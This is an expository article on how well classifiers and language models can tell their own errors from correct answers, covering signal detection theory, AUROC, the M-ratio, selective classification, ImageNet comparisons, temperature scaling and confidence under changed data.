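Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, turns the argument into a calculation. Suppose a model must distinguish scans with a tumour from equally common healthy scans, and gets one noisy reading $x$ from each scan. The readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of $d'/2$ for tumour scans and $-d'/2$ for healthy ones, so $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The model answers "tumour" if $x$ is above 0 and "healthy" otherwise, and its confidence rises with the distance of $x$ from 0.

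Its accuracy is $a = \Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. To find the AUROC, take two tumour scans with independent readings $X$ and $Y$; healthy scans behave as their mirror image, so they give the same result. $X$ leads to a right answer, $Y$ leads to a wrong one and the right answer has the higher confidence when

$$X > 0, \quad Y < 0, \quad X + Y > 0$$

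The sum $X + Y$ has mean $d'$ and variance 2, so it is positive with probability $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$. That probability includes the cases in which both readings are positive, which have probability $a^2$. The rest divides equally between cases in which only $X$ is positive and cases in which only $Y$ is. Half of the rest is therefore the probability we want, and dividing it by $a(1-a)$, the chance that $X$ gives a right answer and $Y$ a wrong one, gives

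$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2}) - a^2}{2a(1-a)}$$

| $d'$ | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

In this model, Kruger and Dunning's claim holds for discrimination, because a weak reading produces more errors and leaves less information for telling them from right answers.

The claim does not hold for calibration. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an answer is right given its reading is

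$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d'|x|}}$$

A model that reports this number is perfectly calibrated at every $d'$. With $d' = 0.5$, its average confidence is 0.6 and it is right 60% of the time. But it can't single out safe answers. Its confidence would reach 0.9 in only about 2 of every 100,000 cases, compared with nearly half of all cases when $d' = 2$.

Overconfidence requires a separate mistake, such as using the wrong $d'$ in the formula. If the real $d'$ is 0.5 but the model calculates its confidence using 2, its average confidence is 0.78 while its accuracy stays at 60%. Its AUROC is still 0.58, because the mistake doesn't change how the readings rank by confidence. Developers with labelled examples could correct the overconfidence by recalibrating the model, but they would need a better reading to improve the AUROC.

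### Correcting for the difficulty of the task

Because AUROC rises with $d'$, a low value has two possible explanations. The reading may contain little information, or the confidence may fail to use information that the answer did use. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, argue that studies of language models have mostly ignored this problem, and they recommend a measure from psychology called meta-$d'$. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that a model actually gave. Dividing it by the model's real $d'$ gives the M-ratio:

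$$M_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

An M-ratio of 1 means that a model's confidence reflects all the information behind its answers. An unbiased model with 84% accuracy has a $d'$ of 2. If its AUROC is 0.66, which an ideal observer would produce with a $d'$ of 1, its M-ratio is about 0.5. A model with 60% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.58 has an M-ratio of 1. Its confidence separates errors from correct answers less well than the first model's, but only because it has less information behind its answers.

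Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three yes-or-no tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence ratings used most, but not all, of the information available for its answers. AUROC mostly rose with $d'$, with a rank correlation of 0.9 across the nine combinations of model and task. However, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio on the positive-sentence task than Mistral-Medium-2508 had on the speech-or-writing task.

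The M-ratio and AUROC measure different things, and a hospital choosing between two models would still care about AUROC. A model can have a high M-ratio because it makes full use of a poor reading, but that doesn't help a patient whose tumour it misses.

Meta-$d'$ also depends on the assumptions of signal detection theory. Psychologists designed it for tasks with two possible answers. Researchers can apply it to open-ended questions by scoring each answer as right or wrong, but Servajean and Servajean warn that this may break the assumptions. If a model gathers more evidence after answering, its M-ratio can exceed 1, because its confidence draws on information that its answer did not. Servajean and Servajean add that recent work has questioned whether the M-ratio is fully independent of $d'$.

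The standard version also assumes that the two distributions of evidence have equal spread. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested a related assumption on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered factual questions. He measured evidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. In all 42 conditions, the estimated spread of this evidence was greater among right answers than among wrong ones. This is a reason for caution in applying the equal-spread formulas to language models, though it does not test meta-$d'$ directly, because meta-$d'$ assumes equal spread for the two kinds of input rather than for right and wrong answers.

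### A model that is usually wrong but can tell when it is guessing

A weak model can separate its errors from its correct answers much better than the table above suggests if some inputs are far more informative than others and its confidence reflects the difference. For example, a classifier with ten equally common labels might recognise 20% of its inputs with certainty and answer these with confidence 1. It has no information about the rest, so it picks a label at random with confidence 0.1.

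Out of 100 inputs, it gets the 20 it recognises right and about 8 of its 80 guesses. Its accuracy is 28%, and it is perfectly calibrated, since the answers at 1 are always right and the guesses are right a tenth of the time. All 72 of its errors have a confidence of 0.1. A randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen error with probability 20/28, and ties with it otherwise:

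$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{20}{28} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{8}{28} \approx 0.86$$

The one-reading model needs more than 84% accuracy to do as well. It assumes that every input yields a reading with the same $d'$ and the same normal noise. Readings close to 0 and far from 0 come from the same overlapping distributions, so even a confident answer could be wrong. The ten-label classifier instead gets perfect information from a fifth of its inputs and none from the rest.

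Some of the advantage comes from having ten labels. With only two, a classifier that recognises 20% of its inputs and guesses the rest is right 60% of the time, because half of its guesses are correct. Its AUROC is 0.67, still better than the one-reading model's 0.58 at the same accuracy. With 1,000 labels, a guess is almost never correct, and the AUROC is 0.998 at an accuracy of about 20%.

The argument that recognising an error takes the same knowledge as avoiding it is also weaker when a task has more than two labels. In a yes-or-no task, a model with good evidence that its answer is wrong can switch to the other answer, so its confidence in its final answer should never fall below 0.5. With ten labels, a model can have good evidence that its answer is wrong but none about which of the other nine is right.

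Low accuracy alone doesn't produce good discrimination. A classifier that gives the same 100 answers but assigns each a confidence of 0.28 flags no errors, like model A in the stock-market example. If half of the unrecognised inputs resemble familiar ones, and the classifier gives its guesses on them a confidence of 1, accuracy is still 28%, but the AUROC drops to 0.68 and only 40% of the answers at confidence 1 are right. This false recognition is the machine version of what Kruger and Dunning describe. How much it harms error detection depends on how often it happens, which can't be determined from overall accuracy.

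In Cacioli's experiments, accuracy and discrimination moved in opposite directions within the same network. He varied the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 2. Like temperature scaling, this divides the raw scores by a number, but the model then picks its tokens at random from the altered probabilities, so its answers change too. At higher temperatures, accuracy fell in every condition, from 59.2% to 33.6% for one model on trivia questions. AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 in all six combinations of model and dataset.

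Cacioli attributes the rise to a wider spread of log-probabilities rather than a gain in knowledge. Random sampling probably adds many errors that are easy to spot, because the model picks tokens to which it gave a low probability. The result shows that accuracy and AUROC need not rise together. The exact accuracies are less certain, because a manual check found that the automatic scoring had rejected 30.1% of the correct answers.

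### Where a selective classifier loses accuracy

Such differences affect accuracy in selective prediction, where a classifier answers only the inputs it is most confident about. With a perfect ordering, the 28%-accurate classifier could answer 28 of 100 inputs without error. In practice, it answers the 20 it recognises and guesses on 8 more, getting fewer than one of those right on average, so its accuracy at 28% coverage is about 74%. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from the perfect ordering the selective-classification gap. Here the gap is 26 percentage points at 28% coverage and zero at 20% coverage, where the classifier makes no errors.

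They break the gap at each coverage $c$ into five sources:

$$\text{gap}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}} + \varepsilon_{\text{capacity}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{data}} + \varepsilon_{\text{other}}$$

Noise is the uncertainty that remains even for the best possible predictor. If the 80 unrecognised inputs are blank images, even a better model could not tell which eight guesses will succeed. The noise term is the average error rate that the best predictor would have on the inputs the model chooses to answer.

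Errors due to limited capacity are those a better model would avoid. If the 80 images are legible but the network is too simple to read them, developers can reduce the gap by using a larger network or by training the simple network to imitate a larger one.

The misranking term measures how badly the confidence orders the answers. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true chance that the model's answer to input $x$ is right. A perfect ranker would answer the inputs with the highest $\eta$, which form a set $A^*_c$, while the model answers the set $A_c$ with the highest confidence. The term is the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong set:

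$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = E[\eta(x) \mid A^*_c] - E[\eta(x) \mid A_c]$$

This term is zero at every coverage for the 28%-accurate classifier, because the classifier always answers the inputs it recognises before those on which it guesses. The term would be positive if the classifier gave false recognitions a confidence of 1.

Finite data adds random error to the measured gap. With $n$ test examples, this error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The last term covers practical problems. Training may stop before finding the best model of its kind, and the data may change after training, which can worsen both the answers and their ordering.

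The budget works better as a list of causes than as an exact sum. Suppose "yes" is the right answer in 30% of cases, nothing in the inputs shows which, and the model always says "yes". At 30% coverage, a perfect ordering would select only correct answers, but the model is right only 30% of the time, so the gap is 0.7. The printed formulas give 0.3 for noise and zero for both capacity and misranking, which leaves 0.4 unexplained. The problem is the capacity formula, which compares the chance that the model is right with the chance that the answer is "yes", and these are equal here. The verbal description of capacity, which compares the model with the best possible one, would give the missing 0.4.

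Rabanser and Papernot also varied the sources one at a time. On an artificial dataset and two sets of photographs, networks with more capacity came closer to the perfect ordering, and noisier labels moved them further away. However, the gap from the perfect ordering depends on accuracy as well as confidence, so a larger network can have a smaller gap without being any better at telling its errors from its correct answers. For example, if a model gives every answer the same confidence, its gap at 40% coverage is 60 points when its accuracy is 40%, but 5 points when its accuracy is 95%.

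Skill and error detection often improve together, partly because both can depend on the same probabilities. When a model's confidence is its largest softmax probability, better estimates of the label probabilities make its answers more accurate and tend to improve their ranking by confidence. But Rabanser and Papernot note that a separate score can reduce misranking without making the answers more accurate.

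### Why rescaling the confidence rarely helps

AUROC depends only on which of two answers has the higher confidence. If a recalibration method replaces every confidence $\hat p$ with $\phi(\hat p)$, and $\phi$ always increases, then

$$\hat p_{\text{right}} > \hat p_{\text{wrong}} \iff \phi(\hat p_{\text{right}}) > \phi(\hat p_{\text{wrong}})$$

Every comparison comes out as before, so AUROC can't change, and the model answers the same inputs with the same accuracy at any given coverage. Some methods, such as histogram binning, use a $\phi$ that is flat in places and so gives the same confidence to answers whose confidences used to differ. These ties can raise AUROC only if the old order among those answers was worse than random. Rabanser and Papernot cite a study in which histogram binning, which gives all the answers in a bin one value, consistently lowered AUROC.

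Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because it rescales the raw scores and not the final confidence. Let $z_{\max}$ be the highest raw score for an input. The confidence at temperature $T$ is then

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne \max} e^{-(z_{\max} - z_j)/T}}$$

With two labels the sum has one term. The confidence then depends only on the lead of the top label over the other, so a larger lead means a higher confidence at every temperature and the order never changes. With three or more labels, the sum also depends on how the remaining labels share the scores. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three:

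| Input | Raw scores | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| B | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Input A has two labels that score moderately below its top label, while input B has one that scores just below its top label and one that scores far below. Raising the temperature considerably increases the probability of both of A's lower labels relative to its top label. B's second label was already almost as probable as its top label, so its relative probability can rise only a little, and only the third label's rises much. The two inputs have equal confidence at a temperature of about 1.72. Above that, B's confidence is higher, so a selective classifier would answer B before A.

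Such a swap doesn't necessarily put a right answer ahead of a wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot report that earlier studies found small improvements from temperature scaling. In their own tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, it improved ECE every time but left the gap largely unchanged.

To change the order more substantially, developers need a score that uses information the softmax confidence leaves out. Rabanser and Papernot got the largest reductions in the gap by training five networks from different starting points and averaging their predictions, which lowers the confidence of answers the networks disagree on. Averaging also changes some of the answers, so part of the benefit may come from higher accuracy. Developers can instead use a loss predictor that reads the model's internal features. This leaves the answers unchanged and improves error detection if those features contain signs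 of error that the softmax confidence misses.

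## Are more accurate image classifiers better at spotting their own mistakes?

Hundreds of trained image classifiers are publicly available for the same task, which is to sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark, into 1,000 categories. Researchers can run them on the same labelled images and test whether the more accurate classifiers also better distinguish their errors from their correct answers.

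Early comparisons concerned calibration. In 2017, Guo and colleagues observed that larger networks were more accurate but tended to be worse calibrated. Later work on newer designs did not find this pattern. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reviews this later work and concludes that calibration is hard to predict because it depends more on the type of network than on size or accuracy.

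The largest of these comparisons, by Galil and colleagues, covered 523 ImageNet classifiers and also measured discrimination. It used each network's softmax probability as its confidence. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, so every network detected its own errors much better than chance, but accuracy did not predict which networks did this best. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.03, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was also close to zero.

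Within a family of networks that share a design, accuracy and AUROC were often strongly correlated, but the direction varied by family. Of the 43 families that Galil and colleagues list, more accurate members had higher AUROC in 24 and lower AUROC in 18, and one family had no trend. The table shows the correlation for six of the larger families, and a positive number means that more accurate members had higher AUROC.

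| Family | Networks | Accuracy and AUROC | Accuracy and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 31 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.64 | −0.90 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 | −0.45 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 | 0.89 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

Many of the other families have only four to nine members, which is too few for a reliable correlation. Four networks in random order, for example, would give a perfect positive correlation one time in 24. But the split is just as even among the 15 families with at least ten members, where eight correlations with AUROC are positive and seven are negative.

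### An accurate network that never reaches 95%

EfficientNet-V2-XL is highly accurate but had the lowest AUROC of all 523 networks. Even if it can abstain as often as necessary, no confidence threshold makes at least 95% of its remaining answers correct, because more than 5% of its most confident answers are wrong. ViT-B/32-SAM is less accurate overall but exceeds 95% accuracy whenever it classifies fewer than half of the images. The best network in the study, also a vision transformer (ViT), reached 95% accuracy while classifying 80% of the images and 99% while classifying 47%.

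Some less accurate networks were also good at spotting their own mistakes. MobileNetV3 Small, a network designed for phones, classified 68% of images correctly and had an AUROC of 0.862, slightly above the median of 0.85. However, the network with the highest AUROC also had the fourth-highest accuracy, so the study does not show that accuracy and error detection conflict.

One objection to such comparisons is that AUROC can rise when a network makes more mistakes. Suppose five answers, in order of falling confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. AUROC is 5/6, because one right answer ranks below one wrong one. If the fourth answer were also wrong, accuracy would drop from 60% to 40% and AUROC would rise to 1. Galil and colleagues reply that a real network would rarely change an answer and keep the same confidence in it. They add that the rise in AUROC is correct, because the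 second network is better at showing its user which answers to trust. Their correlation of 0.03 also doesn't suggest that AUROC is generally higher for less accurate networks.

### The effect of training

Networks differ in many ways besides accuracy, so a correlation across networks is weak evidence about causes. Galil and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of networks that differed only in one training method. The most helpful method was distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the output of another network, its teacher. Distillation almost always raised AUROC, and it improved calibration more than the other methods did. It worked even when the teacher was much worse than the student on both measures, so the student can't simply have copied good confidence from its teacher.

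Distillation also changed the relation between accuracy and self-assessment. Higher accuracy went with lower AUROC in ordinary XCiT networks, but with higher AUROC in distilled ones. In all four families that the study includes in both ordinary and distilled versions, the correlation of accuracy with AUROC was higher among the distilled networks, and its correlation with calibration was lower. Three of these distilled families have only four members, but the XCiT comparison involves 28 networks on each side. Since the ordinary and distilled XCiT networks share the same design, the change of sign must come from the training or from which networks developers chose to publish.

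Vision transformers of much the same design also varied widely depending on how they were trained. Some training recipes produced the best networks in the study on every measure, and others produced mediocre ones. Galil and colleagues ruled out the obvious explanations. Training first on a larger image collection raised AUROC by an average of only 0.0016 across eight matched pairs. The successful recipes did not all use the same optimiser, and two of them did not use advanced methods of altering the training images. The only remaining difference was that the successful recipes processed 4,096 images at a time and the others 2,048 or fewer, but Galil and colleagues doubted that this could explain such a large gap.

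Temperature scaling raised AUROC in most of the 523 networks. This seems to conflict with Rabanser and Papernot's finding that temperature scaling left the selective-classification gap largely unchanged in three networks on CIFAR-100. The results may differ because the networks needed opposite corrections. AUROC tended to rise in networks that needed a temperature below 1, which increases confidence, and to fall in those that needed one above 1. Overconfident networks, such as the one Guo and colleagues corrected on CIFAR-100, need a temperature above 1.

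With 1,000 labels, a lower temperature can change the order considerably. Consider two images:

| Image | Lead over second label | Lead over the other 998 | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.997 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

For image A, the network gives one label far more probability than any other, but 998 very unlikely labels together account for almost half of the total. For image B, two labels are nearly tied. Lowering the temperature nearly removes the many tiny probabilities, so A now ranks above B in confidence. If the network's mistakes are usually on near-ties like B, the new ranking is better.

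The study also covered CLIP, a 2021 model that learned from pairs of images and captions. CLIP can classify photographs without training on the ImageNet labels by comparing each image with the name of each category. Nine versions used this way ranked in the same order by accuracy and by AUROC. The more accurate versions tended to be worse calibrated. Adding a layer trained on ImageNet labels made CLIP much more accurate but worsened the calibration of some versions. These results may not apply to the models that now handle text and images together, because those models are much larger than CLIP.

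### Repairing the confidence score

If a network's errors are hard to detect from its softmax probabilities, the network may lack the information needed to detect them, or softmax may discard that information. Cattelan and Silva (2023) tested the second explanation on 84 ImageNet classifiers in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. They kept the networks and their answers the same and changed only the formula that converts raw scores into a confidence value.

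Comparing networks of different accuracy requires a measure that does not reward accuracy itself. A common measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is the error rate among the answers given, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Galil and colleagues show that AURC rewards accuracy, using two imaginary networks that give every answer the same confidence, one with 20% accuracy and the other with 80%. Neither can detect any errors, yet their AURCs are 0.8 and 0.2, respectively.

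An older correction subtracts the area that the same answers would have with a perfect ordering, which is about 0.48 for the first network and 0.02 for the second. The remaining excess is 0.32 for the first and 0.18 for the second, so the measure still favours the more accurate network. Cattelan and Silva go one step further and divide by the largest excess that an uninformative confidence would produce:

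$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{\text{error rate} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Both imaginary networks now score 1, and any network with a perfect ordering scores 0, whatever its accuracy.

The most successful replacement for softmax was logit normalisation ("logit" is another name for a raw score). The first step is to measure the overall size of an image's raw scores $z_k$ with a formula called the $p$-norm:

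$$\lVert z \rVert_p = \Bigl(\sum_k |z_k|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

For $p = 2$ this is the ordinary length of a vector, and a larger $p$ gives more weight to the largest scores. The next step is to divide every score by this size. The highest of the results is the new confidence:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\lVert z \rVert_p}$$

Take two images with three possible labels and let $p = 2$:

| Image | Raw scores | Size | Softmax confidence | Normalised confidence |
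|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2, −1, −1 | 2.4 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| D | 6, 3, −9 | 11.2 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

The top label leads by 3 in both images, but softmax ranks D above C because D has only one close rival. Normalisation ranks C above D because C's lead is larger relative to the size of its scores. Like temperature scaling, normalisation keeps each image's top label, but it uses a separate divisor for each image, so it can change the order of the images much more.

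The normalised confidence is not a probability, so a user who needs probabilities must still recalibrate it. Developers also need labelled examples to choose $p$.

Logit normalisation greatly improved the networks whose error detection had been unusually poor for their accuracy. After normalisation, the more accurate of the 84 networks were also better at predicting their own failures. The raw scores of the accurate networks with poor error detection had therefore contained much of the necessary information, but it was lost in the softmax confidence. The correlation of 0.03 that Galil and colleagues found was based on softmax confidence, so it underestimates how well accurate networks can detect their errors with a better score.

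The later result is still a correlation across networks that differ in design, data and training. It might arise because the same internal features support both answers and confidence, as the one-reading model predicts, or because developers of accurate networks also make other choices that improve error detection. The result also depends partly on the measure used. If one of ten answers is wrong, moving it from first to second place in the order of confidence reduces AURC by 0.1, but moving it from ninth to tenth reduces AURC by only about 0.01. Either move raises AUROC by about 0.11. AURC penalises confident errors most, so two studies can reach different conclusions about a network if one uses AURC and the other AUROC.

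### Altered photographs and unfamiliar objects

If more accurate networks detect errors better, a network that loses accuracy on new images might also become worse at detecting its errors. Cattelan and Silva tested this with ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity, and ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs in the same categories. On both, networks became worse at detecting their errors as their accuracy fell. Logit normalisation still helped, but it did not prevent the decline.

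When photographs are corrupted, a user who requires a fixed accuracy can lose coverage both because the network makes more errors and because its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones less reliably. Suppose a network is right on 80% of clean photographs and 60% of corrupted ones, and the user still wants 80% of its answers to be right. Even if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, it can answer at most 60/80, or 75%, of the corrupted images. With a worse ranking, it must abstain on more. A confidence threshold chosen on clean photographs also may not give 80% accuracy on corrupted ones.

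ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 contain only objects from the 1,000 categories. A photograph of anything else has no correct label, so the network should ideally give it low confidence. Galil and colleagues found in a companion study that distillation helps here too, and that vision transformers and CLIP again do well. But success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and compares its answers over many runs, worked well for detecting unfamiliar categories but made networks worse at detecting errors on familiar ones. In MobileNetV3 Small, for example, it lowered the AUROC for error detection from 0.862 to 0.845.

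### More accurate but worse at finding errors

The most direct evidence on whether higher accuracy itself improves error detection comes from training the same network in different ways. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without each of five methods that other researchers had recommended for reducing overconfidence. They repeated every experiment three times. Average AUROC was lower with the method in all 40 comparisons, though some differences were tiny.

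One of the methods, mixup, trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 4.14% to 2.97%. It also seems to have made the networks more accurate. Zhu and colleagues report both AURC and the excess over a perfect ordering. The difference between them is the area for a perfect ordering, which depends only on the error rate $r$:

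$$\text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}} = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

Solving this for $r$ gives the approximate error rates for CIFAR-10:

| Network | Error rate without mixup | With mixup | AUROC without mixup | With mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 6.3% | 5.8% | 0.908 | 0.869 |
| WRNet | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.932 | 0.912 |
| DenseNet | 5.5% | 5.4% | 0.929 | 0.912 |
| ConvMixer | 6.3% | 5.4% | 0.920 | 0.903 |

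With mixup, all four networks made fewer errors, but their remaining errors were harder to detect from confidence. The normalised AURC of ResNet110 also worsened, from 0.13 to 0.23, so the choice of AUROC does not explain the result. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, but AUROC fell by at most 0.01, a drop often small enough to be chance.

Mixup does better on a different measure. If a user sets the threshold low enough to accept 95% of the right answers, it also accepts 45% of the ordinary ResNet110's errors, but only 41% when the network is trained with mixup. Mixup also slightly improves the other three networks on CIFAR-10 by this measure. It apparently moves some errors to the very bottom of the ranking and others higher up than before. It might therefore suit a user who wants to discard only the worst answers, but it is the wrong choice for keeping only the safest.

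Label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence by training a network to give the true label a little less than full probability, did more damage. In ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, it lowered AUROC from 0.908 to 0.819 with almost no change in the error rate. Zhu and colleagues argue that such methods often reduce overconfidence by matching average confidence to accuracy, but make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They call these effects irreversible, unlike those of recalibration. But they measured softmax confidence, and Cattelan and Silva's results suggest that another confidence formula might recover some of the separation that label smoothing appears to destroy.

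These experiments show that a change in training can raise accuracy while lowering discrimination, at least as measured by softmax confidence. Greater accuracy therefore does not by itself make a network better at finding its errors. This is compatible with the trend across the 84 repaired networks, because a training method can harm the confidence score more than the gain in accuracy helps it.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to improve error detection with training methods that favour "flat" solutions, in which small changes to the network's weights have little effect on its performance. They reasoned that right answers with a wide margin should survive such changes. Combining two of these methods raised the AUROC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 from 0.908 to 0.938. ViT-B/32-SAM, the network that exceeded 95% accuracy on half of the ImageNet images, was also trained with a method that seeks flat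 solutions. But flatness can't be the whole explanation, because two other training recipes that produced successful vision transformers used an ordinary optimiser.

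## What happens to confidence when the data change?

Most of the results so far concern new photographs of the same kind as the training photographs. Cattelan and Silva found that networks become worse at ranking right answers above errors when the photographs are corrupted. A change in the data can also worsen calibration, usually because accuracy falls further than confidence does.

### Why accuracy falls further than confidence

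With two labels, softmax turns a lead of 2 in raw score into a confidence of 0.88, and a lead of 4 into 0.98. Training adjusts the scores until answers with large leads are usually right, but only on the training data. On an input unlike the training data, a large lead still becomes a high confidence, even if whatever produced it has nothing to do with the right label.

The one-reading model of tumour detection shows how much depends on the size of the scores. Its readings average 1 for tumour scans and −1 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and a reading of $x$ gives the chosen answer a lead of $2|x|$. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and nobody adjusts the model. Any of three possible replacements would reduce its accuracy to 69%:

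| Scanner | Average readings | Standard deviation | Accuracy | Average confidence | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ±1 | 1 | 84% | 0.84 | 1 |
| Fainter | ±0.25 | 0.5 | 69% | 0.69 | 1 |
| Lower contrast | ±0.5 | 1 | 69% | 0.80 | 2 |
| Noisier | ±1 | 2 | 69% | 0.88 | 4 |

With the fainter scanner, all readings are small, and confidence happens to fall by exactly as much as accuracy. With the lower-contrast scanner, noise still produces readings nearly as large as before, so confidence hardly falls. The noisier scanner produces more extreme readings, which the model treats as strong evidence, so its confidence rises while its accuracy falls. AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.66 with all three scanners, so the change in average confidence does not show how well the model ranks its errors.

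The last column gives the temperature that would restore calibration. A developer who chose the temperature using scans from the original machine would leave it at 1, which is too low for two of the three replacements.

### Very large inputs and merely strange ones

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks become arbitrarily confident if an input is made large enough. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the score of label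 $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The lead of the top label therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and its confidence approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two labels have the same $v_k$ in the region, which is very unlikely in a trained network. Temperature scaling can't prevent it, because a temperature of 2 only doubles the $\alpha$ needed for a given confidence.

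To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing constant until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-category counterpart of CIFAR-100, the median constant was 8.1. Multiplying pushed pixel values past their maximum, so the results were no longer valid images, and they acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to photographs. But after they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the images.

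Radial basis function networks do not become highly confident on inputs far from their training examples. Their scores fade with distance, so every label gets about the same probability. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes how to prevent this high confidence in ReLU networks by adding an extra class, whose probability overtakes those of the original labels as the input moves away from the data.

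Kang, Setlur and colleagues found the opposite tendency in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). As images and texts became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended to drift towards a constant, close to the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each label in the training data, so ten equally common labels would each get a probability of 0.1. The drift appeared across eight datasets, including blurred photographs, sketches of familiar objects and product reviews by new customers.

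Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the signals inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a set of weights, and after training these weights respond mainly to patterns common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so their signals shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, these constants alone produced roughly the label frequencies.

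The two results concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit, which makes the signals inside the network grow too. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images while keeping pixel values in their normal range, and their supporting theory assumes inputs of limited size. Both groups observed high confidence when someone deliberately searches for a harmful input. Hein and colleagues slightly altered noise images to maximize confidence, and average confidence rounded to 1.000 in all four of their ordinary networks. Kang and colleagues found that deliberately altered handwritten digits produced larger internal signals than normal digits and moved the predictions away from the constant answer.

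The drift can also fail to occur when no adversary is involved. One network's estimates of age from photographs of faces moved towards its constant answer when Kang and colleagues blurred the photographs, but away from it when they added speckled noise. The network predicted higher ages for noisier photographs, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur.

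Where a network does fall back on a constant answer as its inputs become stranger, developers can choose what that answer is. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same label earns an average of −3.5, so the best constant answer is to abstain. The network abstained more often as the images became stranger, though it had not been trained on strange images. They compared it with an ordinary classifier that never abstained, which is a weak baseline. They also tested a classifier that abstained when its confidence was below 80%, the break-even point for these rewards, and recalibrated it on labelled examples of the new data. The reward-predicting network's results were closer to this classifier's than to the ordinary one's.

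### Eighty kinds of damaged photograph

Even if a model becomes less confident as the data change, its confidence can fall more slowly than its accuracy. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, the first large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty on changed data. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on 80 damaged versions of each test set, made by applying 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five levels of severity.

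They compared the ordinary softmax confidence with several alternatives. One was temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen on clean photographs. Another was Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. An ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points. Stochastic variational inference learned a range of plausible values for each weight instead of just one. They also tried versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they affect only the last layer.

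Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased, whatever the method. The table gives the median ECE over the damaged versions, and the level that ECE reached or exceeded in the worst quarter of them:

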